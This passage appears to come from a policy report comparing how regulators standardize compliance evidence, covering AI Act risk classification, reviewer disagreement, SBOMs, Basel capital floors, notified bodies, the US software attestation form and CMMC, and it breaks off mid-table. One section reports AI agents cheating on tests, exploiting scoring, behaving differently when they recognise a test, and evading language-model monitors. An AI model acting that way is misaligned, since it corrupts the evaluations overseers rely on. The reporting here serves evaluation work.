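Checking of the disclosures improved least. New York requires an independent auditor, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. In Europe, the Commission doesn't plan to audit the content of the training data summaries, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, though it can act on complaints or alerts from its panel of independent experts. Officials can easily spot an empty list of domains, but they could miss the removal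 of the most controversial sites from a plausible list unless somebody with access to the company's records spoke up.

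## Experiments that hold the system or the test constant

When two New York employers publish different impact ratios, readers can't tell from the reports alone whether the cause is the software, the applicants or the auditors. In a controlled comparison, several people assess the same system to see whether they reach the same result. If they don't, the difference must come from the evidence, the test or the people judging the system.

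To attribute disagreement to the evidence alone, researchers also need to know how often reviewers disagree about a single file. If officials would disagree about Alder's file by itself, researchers can infer little about the two companies' choice of evidence from officials' disagreement about Alder and Birch.

### Which tier?

In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 business systems under drafts of the AI Act. It assessed whether each was AI, within the law's scope, prohibited or high-risk. It classified 19 as high-risk and 44 as low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. It couldn't classify the other 42, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

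Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Many doubts concerned the law's wording. For instance, it is unclear whether software that predicts when a machine will fail is a "safety component" if it isn't part of the machine, and more test results wouldn't answer that question. But appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* says some systems were unclear because details about them were missing, so the wording doesn't account for all 42 unclear cases.

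The study measured doubt within one organization, which wanted legislators to clarify the draft. It did not include a second group that independently classified the same systems.

A later study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final Act to classify 628 German startups by their riskiest product. Reviewers couldn't classify 69 of them (11 percent) from public descriptions. The systems and the method had changed too, so the result doesn't show whether the final text removed most of the earlier uncertainty.

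In the study's one comparison on the same products, five language models voted on each startup's risk tier, and two experienced reviewers then checked the result. Of the 559 startups the reviewers could classify, the models put 197 (35 percent) in the high-risk tier, while the reviewers put 142 (25 percent) there. Changing who applied the law therefore moved about a tenth of the companies out of the high-risk tier. The reviewers might have differed from the models more often if they hadn't seen the models' answers first.

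In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify the same two open-source systems under the amended Act. All five put a hiring tool in the high-risk tier. They disagreed about software that analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics: three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one couldn't tell. The researchers had chosen the scan software because its classification was contestable, so the result doesn't show how often experts disagree. The experts weren't lawyers, and they had seen the output of a tool that classified both systems as high-risk.

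That tool looked for 44 facts relevant to classification. The documentation left 38 of them unknown for the hiring tool and 39 for the scan software. The gaps didn't matter for the hiring tool, because its purpose was enough to classify it. For the scan software, two experts said the documentation alone didn't support the rule the classification tool had applied. A required list of facts would help in such cases if it included the fact the classification depends on.

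Shared examples could help people interpret the wording. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 67 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Although the questionnaire offered explanations, 21 employees had difficulty with particular questions. Participants consulted definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show whether they would have classified the same system the same way.

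The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offers practical examples and is meant to make classification uniform. The appliedAI Institute finished its study before the draft appeared in May. Researchers could test the guidelines by giving the same files to two groups of reviewers, only one of which had read the guidelines.

### One file, three legal experts

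Even after officials agree on a system's tier, they may disagree about whether it complies. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) produced 120 excerpts from technical files for fictional high-risk systems. Three legal experts read each excerpt and rated how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the worst case, they gave a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 for risk management. If a single official had judged that file, the verdict could have depended on which official it was.

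Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient. Without them, agreement rises to 0.786. An authority could reduce such disagreement by training its reviewers together or adding a second reader, without asking companies for anything new. Clearer criteria might also help, because disagreement was greatest over data and over accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where the Act uses broad terms such as "appropriate".

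A language model wrote the excerpts, and the researchers told it to put faults in about two-thirds of them. The experts included law students and couldn't ask a company for more evidence, as an official could. Real reviews might therefore be more consistent, though real files are longer and messier. Giving every file to one language model would remove differences between readers, but it could add a consistent bias. OpenAI's o3 mini, one of the models Marino and colleagues tested, scored 54 percent of the excerpts above the experts' median.

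In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the Act's high-risk requirements into categories. They agreed most about which requirements concerned documentation and least about which pointed to risks specific to AI. The paper cautions that raters from the same profession can agree without being right.

Reviewers can also agree that every item is acceptable but disagree about which items are better. The five experts in the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues rated 37 software requirements that the tool had written from the Act. At least 95 percent of their scores on each criterion were 4 or 5 out of 5, yet their agreement on correctness and completeness was slightly worse than chance. Officials who scored this way would all pass both Alder and Birch but might not be able to say which company deserved an inspection.

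These studies all gave reviewers the same material. They show how much reviewers still disagree when they have the same evidence, but not how much more they would disagree if one had read Alder's page of scores and another had read Birch's 200-page report.

### One AI model, several testers

Government testing institutes have compared methods on the same AI model. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a pilot led by its American, British and Singaporean members. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method and the way a tester had optimized the model to run could both change the results. A tester might, for example, store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory, so two laboratories could report testing the same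 model when they had run slightly different versions.

The pilot was a trial of joint testing on one model, so it can't show how much results usually vary. But the institutes were public, wanted to cooperate and had no product to sell. Companies that choose their own test settings have less reason to make their results comparable, which may contribute to the differences between published benchmark scores.

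*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025) describes how the institutes then tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A translated question may be easier or harder than the original, and graders in two countries may apply different standards for what counts as a safe answer. A lower score in one language therefore doesn't prove that the model is less safe in that language.

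Grading is also difficult when a model acts as an agent. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which followed a joint exercise on agents, noted that automated and human graders may disagree because they interpret a task and its context differently. If an agent sends a customer's address to a colleague, for example, one grader might record a data leak and another a completed task. A common test method must therefore specify the scoring rule, with examples of borderline cases, as well as the tasks and settings.

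### One program, several component lists

Different tools produce different software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components, for the same software, even though American agencies and other buyers rely on these lists. Judging whether an AI system is safe seems much harder than listing a program's components.

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, organized the SBOM Harmonization Plugfest 2024 to find out why. Anchore, a company that took part, writes in *Going All In* that participants produced SBOMs for the same eight pieces of software, which included C++ libraries and Node.js applications. The organizers meant it as a joint study, not a contest.

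Tools can correctly list different numbers of components for the same program, depending on what they count. Suppose Alder's program uses 12 packages directly, those packages need another 88, and developers use 60 more only for testing. One tool might list 12 components, another 100 and a third 160. The count can also depend on whether the tool examines the source code or the finished program, which may contain different components.

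Even complete lists can be hard to match if they give the same component different names. A hospital that searches its suppliers' lists for a faulty component could miss it if a supplier lists it under another name. *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials* (Chase, Christey Coley and Zuk, 2026) describes how medical device manufacturers and others deal with such inconsistencies. The Software Engineering Institute's *Getting Your Software Supply Chain In Tune with SBOM Harmonization* (2025) warns that divergent lists can undermine confidence in a product's quality and security.

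Agreeing on what to count and what to call it would remove much of this variation, because a program's components are a matter of fact. Such an agreement wouldn't establish whether a model is likely to deceive its users. The more limited lesson for AI is that if a law requires a document but doesn't define its contents, companies can all comply and still submit incompatible evidence.

### One loan portfolio, 32 banks

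Banking regulators have allowed evidence to vary even where it determines how much money a firm must hold. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. These estimates determine the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Regulators divide the bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, by this total to get its capital ratio.

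In *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, had 32 major banks assess the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. These differences could move some outlying banks' capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10 percent benchmark, though most banks were closer to it.

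A bank with €10 million of capital has a capital ratio of 10 percent if its model puts its risk-weighted assets at €100 million. A more optimistic model that puts them at €83 million would raise the ratio to 12 percent, and a more cautious one that puts them at €125 million would lower it to 8 percent. If the minimum were 9 percent, whether the bank passed would depend on the model. Of the four tests, comparison was fairly reliable because the banks ranked borrowers in a similar order, but sorting by a fixed threshold was less reliable.

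The Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights to real differences in what the banks owned, so this evidence falls short of showing a collapse.

The spread would probably be wider among AI developers. Banks were estimating the same quantities, had records of past defaults and needed supervisors' approval for their models, whereas AI developers often measure different things and have few records of serious harm to check their estimates against. The closest parallel is banks' estimates for governments and large companies, which seldom default. Banks had little data on those defaults, just as developers have little data on AI catastrophes.

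### A floor under banks' own estimates

The Committee later limited how much a bank can gain from its own model. Under the Basel Committee's current framework, a bank that uses internal models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by a standardized method. Once the rule is fully phased in, the total it uses can't be below 72.5 percent of the standardized figure:

Risk-weighted assets used = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (0.725 × the standardized figure)

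Suppose three banks hold identical loans and €8 million of capital each, and the standardized method gives €100 million. The floor is then €72.5 million.

| | Bank's own figure | Ratio without the floor | Figure used with the floor | Ratio with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic bank | €60 million | 13.3% | €72.5 million | 11.0% |
| Middle bank | €75 million | 10.7% | €75 million | 10.7% |
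| Cautious bank | €90 million | 8.9% | €90 million | 8.9% |

The floor cuts the gap between the highest and lowest ratios from 4.4 percentage points to 2.1. It affects only the optimistic bank, so the other two keep the benefit of their own models.

The floor is a compromise between flexible and standardized evidence, and it has drawbacks. Every bank has to do the standardized calculation as well as its own. If a bank's loans are safer than the standardized method assumes, it has to hold extra capital, and it may respond by making riskier loans. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* also describes how the EU, Britain and the United States have adopted the rules differently.

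An AI authority could do something similar with hiring software. If a common test found that Birch's product missed 20 percent of qualified women, Birch could use its own test to argue for a lower figure, but not one below 14.5 percent. This would work only if both tests measured the same thing on the same scale. A regulator couldn't apply a floor to a safety case that argues in words that a model won't evade human control, because the case contains no number to limit.

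### One hip implant, fourteen notified bodies

In 2012, the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph newspaper tested the notified bodies that assessed medical devices in the EU. Undercover reporters invented an all-metal hip replacement, based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons, and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012).

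Bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the implant provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative told the reporters that the organization was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. Because the implant was deliberately designed to be dangerous, the investigation could identify wrong verdicts as well as inconsistent ones, which studies of real products often can't do.

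But the 14 approaches didn't produce 14 full assessments. The reporters were seeking quotations, and provisional approval isn't a certificate. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reported that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, contract or offer. So the reporters' investigation can't show what share of notified bodies would finally have approved the implant.

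The AI Act also uses notified bodies, so this result applies to it more directly than the results from banking or software inventories. A company that can choose its assessor may look for a lenient one, even if every assessor would receive the same file. But the Act requires few stand-alone systems to go through notified bodies, and the EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices and the organizations that assess them. The 2012 investigation shows how outside verification can fail, but not how often AI assessors will fail.

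### One test, many AI models

An experiment can also keep the test fixed and change the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, has applied the same measure of cheating to several AI models. A model counts as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

Suppose a test of this kind puts three companies' agents through the same 25 scenarios, and they cheat in 1, 8 and 60 percent of runs. An authority couldn't rank the agents this way from the developers' own system cards, because the developers use different tests. With the shared test, it wouldn't have to wonder whether different settings caused the gap between 1 and 60 percent.

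Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because different patterns of cheating can produce the same average. A model that cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23 scores 8 percent, as does one that cheats in 8 percent of runs in every scenario. A customer might be able to avoid the first model's specific fault, but the second could cheat on almost any task. To decide which model was riskier, officials would need the results for each scenario and some indication of how serious the cheating was.

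The choice of scenarios also matters. If they mostly involve programming, a low rate may be weak evidence about an agent that handles insurance claims. Developers can train for this test, as they can for any fixed test, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The scores also do not establish what rate an authority should accept.

Whoever runs the test must also detect the cheating. UK AISI uses a language model to review an agent's reasoning and actions for steps that break the rules. Because this monitor may miss some cases, UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Suppose two models each cheat in 10 percent of runs, but the monitor catches 90 percent of one model's cheating and only half of the other's. Their published rates would be 9 and 5 percent, so the model whose cheating is harder to detect would look safer.

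Cheating can also distort tests of other abilities. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found models that had obtained the solutions or exploited the scoring system. Such a model could look more dangerous than it is in a test of hacking ability, or more competent than it is in a test of whether it can do a job reliably. An official who saw only the scores could not tell that the model had cheated, so the results of a common test need to include the logs.

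## The US government's software security form, 2021 to 2026

The common form the US government chose for its software suppliers was a signed statement about how the company develops software, with no test results or logs. Agencies had to collect it from 2024 until January 2026, when the White House made it optional, citing a risk-based approach. Agencies must still judge the risk of the software they use, but they no longer have to collect a common form of evidence.

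### From the SolarWinds breach to a common form

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and customers installed it. Alleged Russian hackers got into federal agencies this way, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify practices that would make software more secure. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to make agencies comply with NIST's guidance.

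NIST produced the Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of good practices such as protecting the computers on which programmers build software and handling flaws that turn up after release. In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), required agencies to use only software whose makers could attest to following these practices. It gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for everything else, but there was no common form yet.

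In January 2023, NASA sent suppliers its own checklist, which Jackson and Seaton reproduce in *Update to January 2023 Supplier Documentation Requirements for Software Producers*. It required each supplier to summarise what it did for each task in the NIST framework. NASA wasn't yet collecting the answers, and in 2024 it adopted the common form, which has no space for such summaries. Standardization therefore gave NASA less detail about each supplier, but it produced a statement that other agencies could use too.

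OMB postponed the first deadline two days before it arrived. Young (2023), in *Update to Memorandum M-22-18*, gave agencies three months after a common form was approved to collect attestations for critical software, and six months for other software. The memorandum, M-23-16, also exempted free, publicly available products such as web browsers, because users can't negotiate with the companies that make them.

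The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drafted the form and received 110 comments on it. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) lists the resulting changes, including the addition of "to the best of my knowledge" to the statement. That version still required companies to attest that they tracked the origin of all the code in their products. CISA softened this to tracking it "to the greatest extent feasible" before OMB approved the form in March 2024.

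### What a company signed

According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign. The signature covered four groups of practices:

- The company develops and builds software in secure environments. It keeps these environments separate, monitors access to them, requires more than a password to log in, and encrypts sensitive data.
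- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps records of where its own code and outside components came from.
- It checks for security flaws before each release, has a process for dealing with them, and lets outsiders report new ones.

A company could sign once for all its products, and the statement stayed binding for future versions unless the company told agencies that its practices had changed. The company did not have to attach test results, access logs, a description of its methods, or a list of a product's components (an SBOM). An agency could use the software once it had the signed form.

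| Layer | What the form fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The same fields for every agency | Extra questions from individual agencies |
| Required content | A statement covering the four groups of practices | How the company carries them out |
| Test method | NIST guidance as the baseline for outside assessors | How a company that signs for itself checks its own practices |
| Pass threshold | Every practice, or an accepted plan for the missing ones | How much effort is "good-faith" or "feasible" |
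| Who verifies | An approved assessor, if the company chose that route | Whether anyone checks a company's own statement |

The first group of practices addresses the kind of attack that hit SolarWinds, in which the maker's own update carried the malicious code. But a company that didn't know hackers were inside its systems could have signed the form in good faith. An agency comparing two signed forms also couldn't tell which supplier was safer, because both would contain the same sentences.

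A company could submit a report from an outside assessor instead of signing the form. The assessor had to be certified under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency. Such a report could contain real evidence about the company's practices, but the company could avoid this scrutiny by signing the form unless an agency insisted on an assessment.

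A company that couldn't attest to a practice had to say which one, explain how it was limiting the risk, and submit a plan for fixing the problem. The agency could keep using the software only if it accepted the plan and asked OMB for an extension. In its 2023 notice, CISA estimated the cost of the paperwork by assuming that 16,688 companies would file forms and 14,105 would prepare plans. Officials evidently expected gaps to be common, but these assumptions weren't findings about companies' security.

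CISA opened a central online repository for the forms in March 2024. NASA checked there first, and if it found an attestation, it asked the supplier for nothing more. The government's data catalogue lists the repository as non-public in *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, so researchers can't count the forms or look for gaps as they did with the EU's training-data summaries. Not every agency used the repository. The Department of the Interior, on its *Secure Software Development Attestation* page, told suppliers to email the form to the department and not to submit it to the repository.

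### How the mandate ended

In January 2025, during the last days of his presidency, Biden tried to strengthen the process with an executive order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* describes the order, which would have had CISA check centrally whether attestations were complete and tell suppliers and agencies about any deficiencies. The order also called for making attestation part of federal contracting rules.

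President Trump removed both instructions in June 2025. His administration argued in an accompanying fact sheet that individual departments were better placed to make technical decisions because they could weigh those decisions against their budgets. Many in the industry took the change as a sign that the administration disliked the attestation requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

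OMB's director ended the mandate on 23 January 2026 by issuing M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which rescinded both earlier memoranda. It requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and to match their security checks to their own "risk determinations and mission needs". Agencies may still use the common form.

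Vought objected that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. His memorandum includes no figures on the cost of the process or its effect on breaches.

Both policies took account of risk. Under M-22-18, an agency could demand an outside assessment or an SBOM if the software was critical enough, and NIST suggested closer monitoring and more detailed evidence for higher-risk cases. The common form set a minimum, and agencies could add to it. M-26-05 removed that minimum, so an agency can now decide that a low-risk product needs no attestation. This makes the requirements more proportionate for simple products, but only if someone at the agency can tell which products are low-risk.

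### Was the form a burden?

CISA estimated that a response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the time to gather information. It put the total cost to the public at about $13.3 million, or roughly $800 for each company it expected to file. Nearly half of the estimated hours were for preparing plans to fix missing practices, not for filling in the form.

Nicholas Leiserson, a cybersecurity official in the Biden administration, cited the three-hour figure to Cybersecurity Dive in response to the industry's complaints. SAFECode, a software industry group that promotes secure development, also didn't find the form especially burdensome. It reasoned that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly already be following the practices and would only have to say so. Its main concern was that the form covered too little of the NIST framework.

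Other industry groups disagreed. The Business Software Alliance told Cybersecurity Dive that the form had been hard to apply consistently and had diverted resources from managing real risks. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the move away from prescriptive mandates. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said the form created substantial paperwork for suppliers with many products and versions. He added that some agencies had asked follow-up questions of their own or emphasised different parts of the form. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that some agencies had also required modified versions of it.

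Some companies told Schwartz that agencies had asked them to attest to products long past the end of their supported life, which they couldn't do because those products had known security weaknesses. But M-22-18 exempted software developed before 14 September 2022 unless it later had a major update or received continuous changes, so some of these requests probably went beyond the mandate. A refusal could still alert an agency that it was running software nobody maintained.

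These complaints are partly about a lack of standardization. If all agencies had accepted the same form and asked for nothing more, suppliers with many government customers would have had less work. Suppose a supplier sells to 20 agencies and each form takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. The supplier could complete one shared form in that time, but 20 different forms would take nearly 67 hours. Even if only five agencies asked for a form, the supplier would spend almost 17 hours. Separate forms would take less time than a shared one only if nearly all the agencies asked for nothing.

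People on both sides worried about that risk. The Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the end of the mandate but urged the White House to prevent a patchwork of agency requirements. Allan Friedman, who had led CISA's work on software transparency, wrote that the form was meant to help agencies that lacked the resources to design their own approach and to spare suppliers dozens of different requirements. SAFECode also valued a consistent baseline that agencies could use without devoting scarce expertise to writing their own.

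An agency without specialists, however, still needed someone to judge whether a company's signed claim to follow a recognised set of practices was credible, and whether those practices were enough for a particular use. OMB had recognised this need in 2022, when it required agencies to plan training for the staff who would review attestations.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security "was the real burden", rather than the paperwork. A wilfully false statement on the form could be a crime. Leiserson saw legal exposure as an advantage, because a signed promise makes it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that breaks it.

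Both men describe the same effect. Signing can be much riskier for a company that is unsure of its practices than for one that is sure, so the unsure company has a reason to investigate first. That investigation could improve security even if no official reads the form. The risk could also lead a careful company to pay lawyers for weeks of review that wouldn't improve its software. In **SBOM Regs Rolled Back**, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objects that the government made suppliers liable before establishing which practices reliably produce more secure software.

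### What agencies have done since

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, dropped its attestation policy for a legal reason. Koses explains in *Acquisition Letter MV-2026-01 and GSA Class Deviation CD-2026-02 Supplement 2* that the policy existed to carry out M-22-18, which OMB had rescinded. Koses did not report that attestations had failed or that GSA had found its software to be low-risk, and the cancellation doesn't mean GSA now asks suppliers for nothing.

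Other agencies' requirements are less clear. NASA's *Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Resources and Knowledge* page lists the old memoranda and the repository, but it is undated and doesn't show whether NASA still requires the form. There appears to be no public count of how many agencies have kept the form, written their own or stopped asking for one.

Lawyers who advise suppliers made predictions soon after the change. Davis Wright Tremaine told suppliers to keep expecting the common form and variations of it. Covington lawyers wrote on their blog, Inside Government Contracts, that it was uncertain whether and how quickly agencies would develop their own processes. Mayer Brown warned suppliers in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* that they could no longer rely on a single federal framework.

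Agencies have somewhat more common guidance on SBOMs than they had in January. M-26-05 lets agencies decide whether to ask for these lists of software components, as M-22-18 did. Under M-22-18, an agency that required a list had to get it in one of a few recognised data formats, but M-26-05 doesn't prescribe a format. It does specify that a list for a cloud service should describe the live system that customers use, not a test version.

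In July 2026 CISA published a revised baseline for what an SBOM should contain, replacing guidance from 2021 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). The government is therefore still standardizing the content of these lists while letting each agency decide whether to ask for them. A shared baseline could still spread if large agencies write it into their contracts, and it would help with the mismatched lists that different tools produce for the same software.

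### Why nobody knows whether it worked

No published measurement shows that the form made federal software more secure, or that dropping it has made software less secure. OMB was right to call the process unproven, but the replacement is also unproven. Soon after the change, Schwartz told Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say whether the change would meaningfully affect security.

The mandate was also short. According to NASA, agencies needed attestations for critical software by 8 June 2024 and for all covered software by 8 September 2024. The full requirement then lasted about sixteen months, and companies with plans to improve could get extensions. A supplier that started rebuilding its development systems in response might barely have finished by the time the requirement ended.

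OMB's planned statistics wouldn't have shown whether suppliers had improved their practices. Young told agencies in 2023 that OMB would collect the number of products that didn't meet the minimum requirements, along with figures on plans, extensions and waivers. A fall in the number of non-compliant products could also mean that agencies had stopped using weak products or that more executives had been willing to sign. To tell these explanations apart, officials would have needed to inspect a sample of the companies that signed.

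Even if some agencies keep the form and others drop it, comparing them won't be easy either. Most of the software the government buys is also sold to private companies, so a supplier that improves its practices for an agency that requires the form improves the product for every customer. Agencies that dropped the form could still benefit from it, and breach rates might be the same in both groups even if the form worked.

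The narrower claims in the dispute would be easier to measure. Researchers could record how many hours suppliers spend on each agency's requirements, and check whether agencies without security specialists have replaced the form with their own assessment. If those agencies now accept whatever a supplier sends, ending the mandate gave them more discretion than they can use.

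## The record of older software security certification

Several older security schemes required more evidence than the federal attestation form, but each left a different gap. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, specified how thoroughly a laboratory had to examine a product but let the vendor decide what the examination covered. American defence contractors all answered the same 110 questions but scored their own answers. Companies that order a SOC 2 report choose their own safeguards and pay an auditor to examine them.

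### Common Criteria: the same level for different claims

A vendor that wants a certificate first writes a security target, which defines the parts of the product the laboratory will examine, the threats the product should resist, and the security functions it performs. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, determines how much design evidence the laboratory sees and how thoroughly it tests. ISO (2022) describes the levels as predefined packages of assurance requirements. A separate methodology lists the minimum steps an evaluator must take (atsec, *Developer intro to CC*, 2024).

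A higher level gives a buyer more confidence that the product meets its security target, but the target may be undemanding. Suppose two vendors submit firewalls for level 4, and both have the same flaw in the web page where administrators change settings. The first vendor includes that page in its security target. The second leaves it out and assumes that administrators will connect only from a locked room. The laboratory could catch the flaw in the first firewall and still certify the second at level 4.

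Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, by a company that sells security products, reports that vendors typically drew a narrow boundary around what was evaluated to speed up the process, then advertised the assurance level without mentioning the boundary. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, also by a vendor, reports that differing functional requirements made products very difficult to compare. Neither company gives a count of misleading certificates, but the American authorities changed their scheme in a way that addressed this complaint.

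The remedy was the protection profile, a list of security requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. Profiles already existed, but vendors could get a certificate without one. In 2013 the National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the US scheme under the National Security Agency (NSA), stopped accepting evaluations based on levels, and it has since required each product to comply exactly with a profile for its technology. Officials, vendors, academics and laboratories write the functional and test requirements together, according to NSA (2023). Approved laboratories test the products and a government body validates the results, according to NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*.

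The profiles therefore standardize the required content, much of the test method and the pass threshold. If a shared firewall profile had covered the settings page, the second vendor could not have left it out.

Speed was another reason for the change. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, describes an "arms race" towards higher levels, in which vendors had to produce more and more evidence and laboratories took longer to review it. A profile limits that work to what matters for the product type. But a laboratory has nothing to test a product against until someone writes a profile for its type, and an undated Forum Systems article counted only 22 approved profiles. There appear to be no official figures on how many products the change excluded or how much time it saved.

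Under exact compliance, a vendor also can't use the certificate to prove that protections beyond the profile work, and a buyer who wants a deeper examination has to arrange it separately. The levels remain in the 2022 edition of the standard, and vendors can still use them in other countries' schemes, so a buyer has to know which kind of evaluation a certificate represents.

If regulators adopted profiles for AI, a profile for hiring software could require Alder and Birch to report the same measures on suitable test data. But a company with a new kind of AI product would have to wait for a committee to write a profile, or sell without a certificate if the law allowed it.

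### Defence contractors that marked their own work

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies. Those that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. They had until the end of 2017 to comply. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not doing so consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

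The department published a scoring method that November. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much damage the gap could do. SSE, a company that advises contractors, counts 44 requirements worth 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no points, but nobody can score a company without one. The lowest possible score is therefore:

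110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = −203

The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* allows partial credit in only a few cases. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. According to Ancitus, another compliance firm, a company that uses it only for remote and privileged users loses 3 points instead of 5.

Suppose a maker of aircraft parts finds that it lacks two 5-point safeguards and four 1-point safeguards, and has only partial multi-factor authentication, which is a 3-point deduction. It subtracts these 17 points from 110 and reports a score of 93. A government assessor then uses the same form, requirements and arithmetic but inspects the company's computers, and finds that six more 5-point safeguards exist only in its written policies. The true score is 63.

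Companies with the same accurate score can have different weaknesses. A company missing four 5-point safeguards scores 90, and so does one missing twenty 1-point safeguards, though each of the first company's gaps could let an attacker do more serious damage. For government assessments, the department's database holds the total but not the result for each requirement, under a contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), so an official who consults only the database can't tell the two companies apart.

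### Self-scores and government checks

DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre, describes basic, medium and high levels of confidence in a score. In a basic assessment, the company scores itself. In a medium assessment, officials review the company's documents, and in a high one they watch its staff demonstrate the safeguards. The department records the officials' scores in the same database as the companies' self-assessed scores, so it should be able to compare the two for each company it has examined.

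The government doesn't appear to have published that comparison. It had assessed 357 entities by the time of the 2024 rule, according to a digest by the assessment firm Coalfire Federal (2024). That is few for an industry of 200,000 companies, though many of them don't hold information that triggers the 110 requirements. The inspector general's finding shows that self-reporting had failed to secure full compliance, but it doesn't show how many points too high the typical company scores itself.

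Surveys commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, provide weaker evidence. ExecutiveGov reported that 69 percent of respondents in 2024 claimed to comply based on a self-assessment. Only 42 percent had submitted a score, and the median score was 60. Some respondents may have counted a plan to fix a gap as compliance, but the scores still showed shortfalls that a yes-or-no answer hid. By comparison, a supplier that signed the standard statement on the federal software form did not report how well it had carried out each practice.

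The average score in the survey then rose from −12 in 2024 to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. But Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026.

The rise doesn't prove that contractors became more secure, or that they inflated their scores. The 2024 average was far below the median, so a relatively small group of very low scores must have pulled it down, and changes in that group could move the average sharply. According to MeriTalk, only 67 percent of respondents in the latest survey had submitted a score. The fall in confidence may be a good sign, because companies preparing for an inspection may have checked their own answers more carefully. The researchers questioned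 contractors in May 2026, when outside assessments were due to start within six months.

### Outside assessors, and a suspension

The department's response to unreliable self-reporting was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it created in 2020 and simplified in 2024. CMMC mostly kept the existing requirements and changed who verifies them:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
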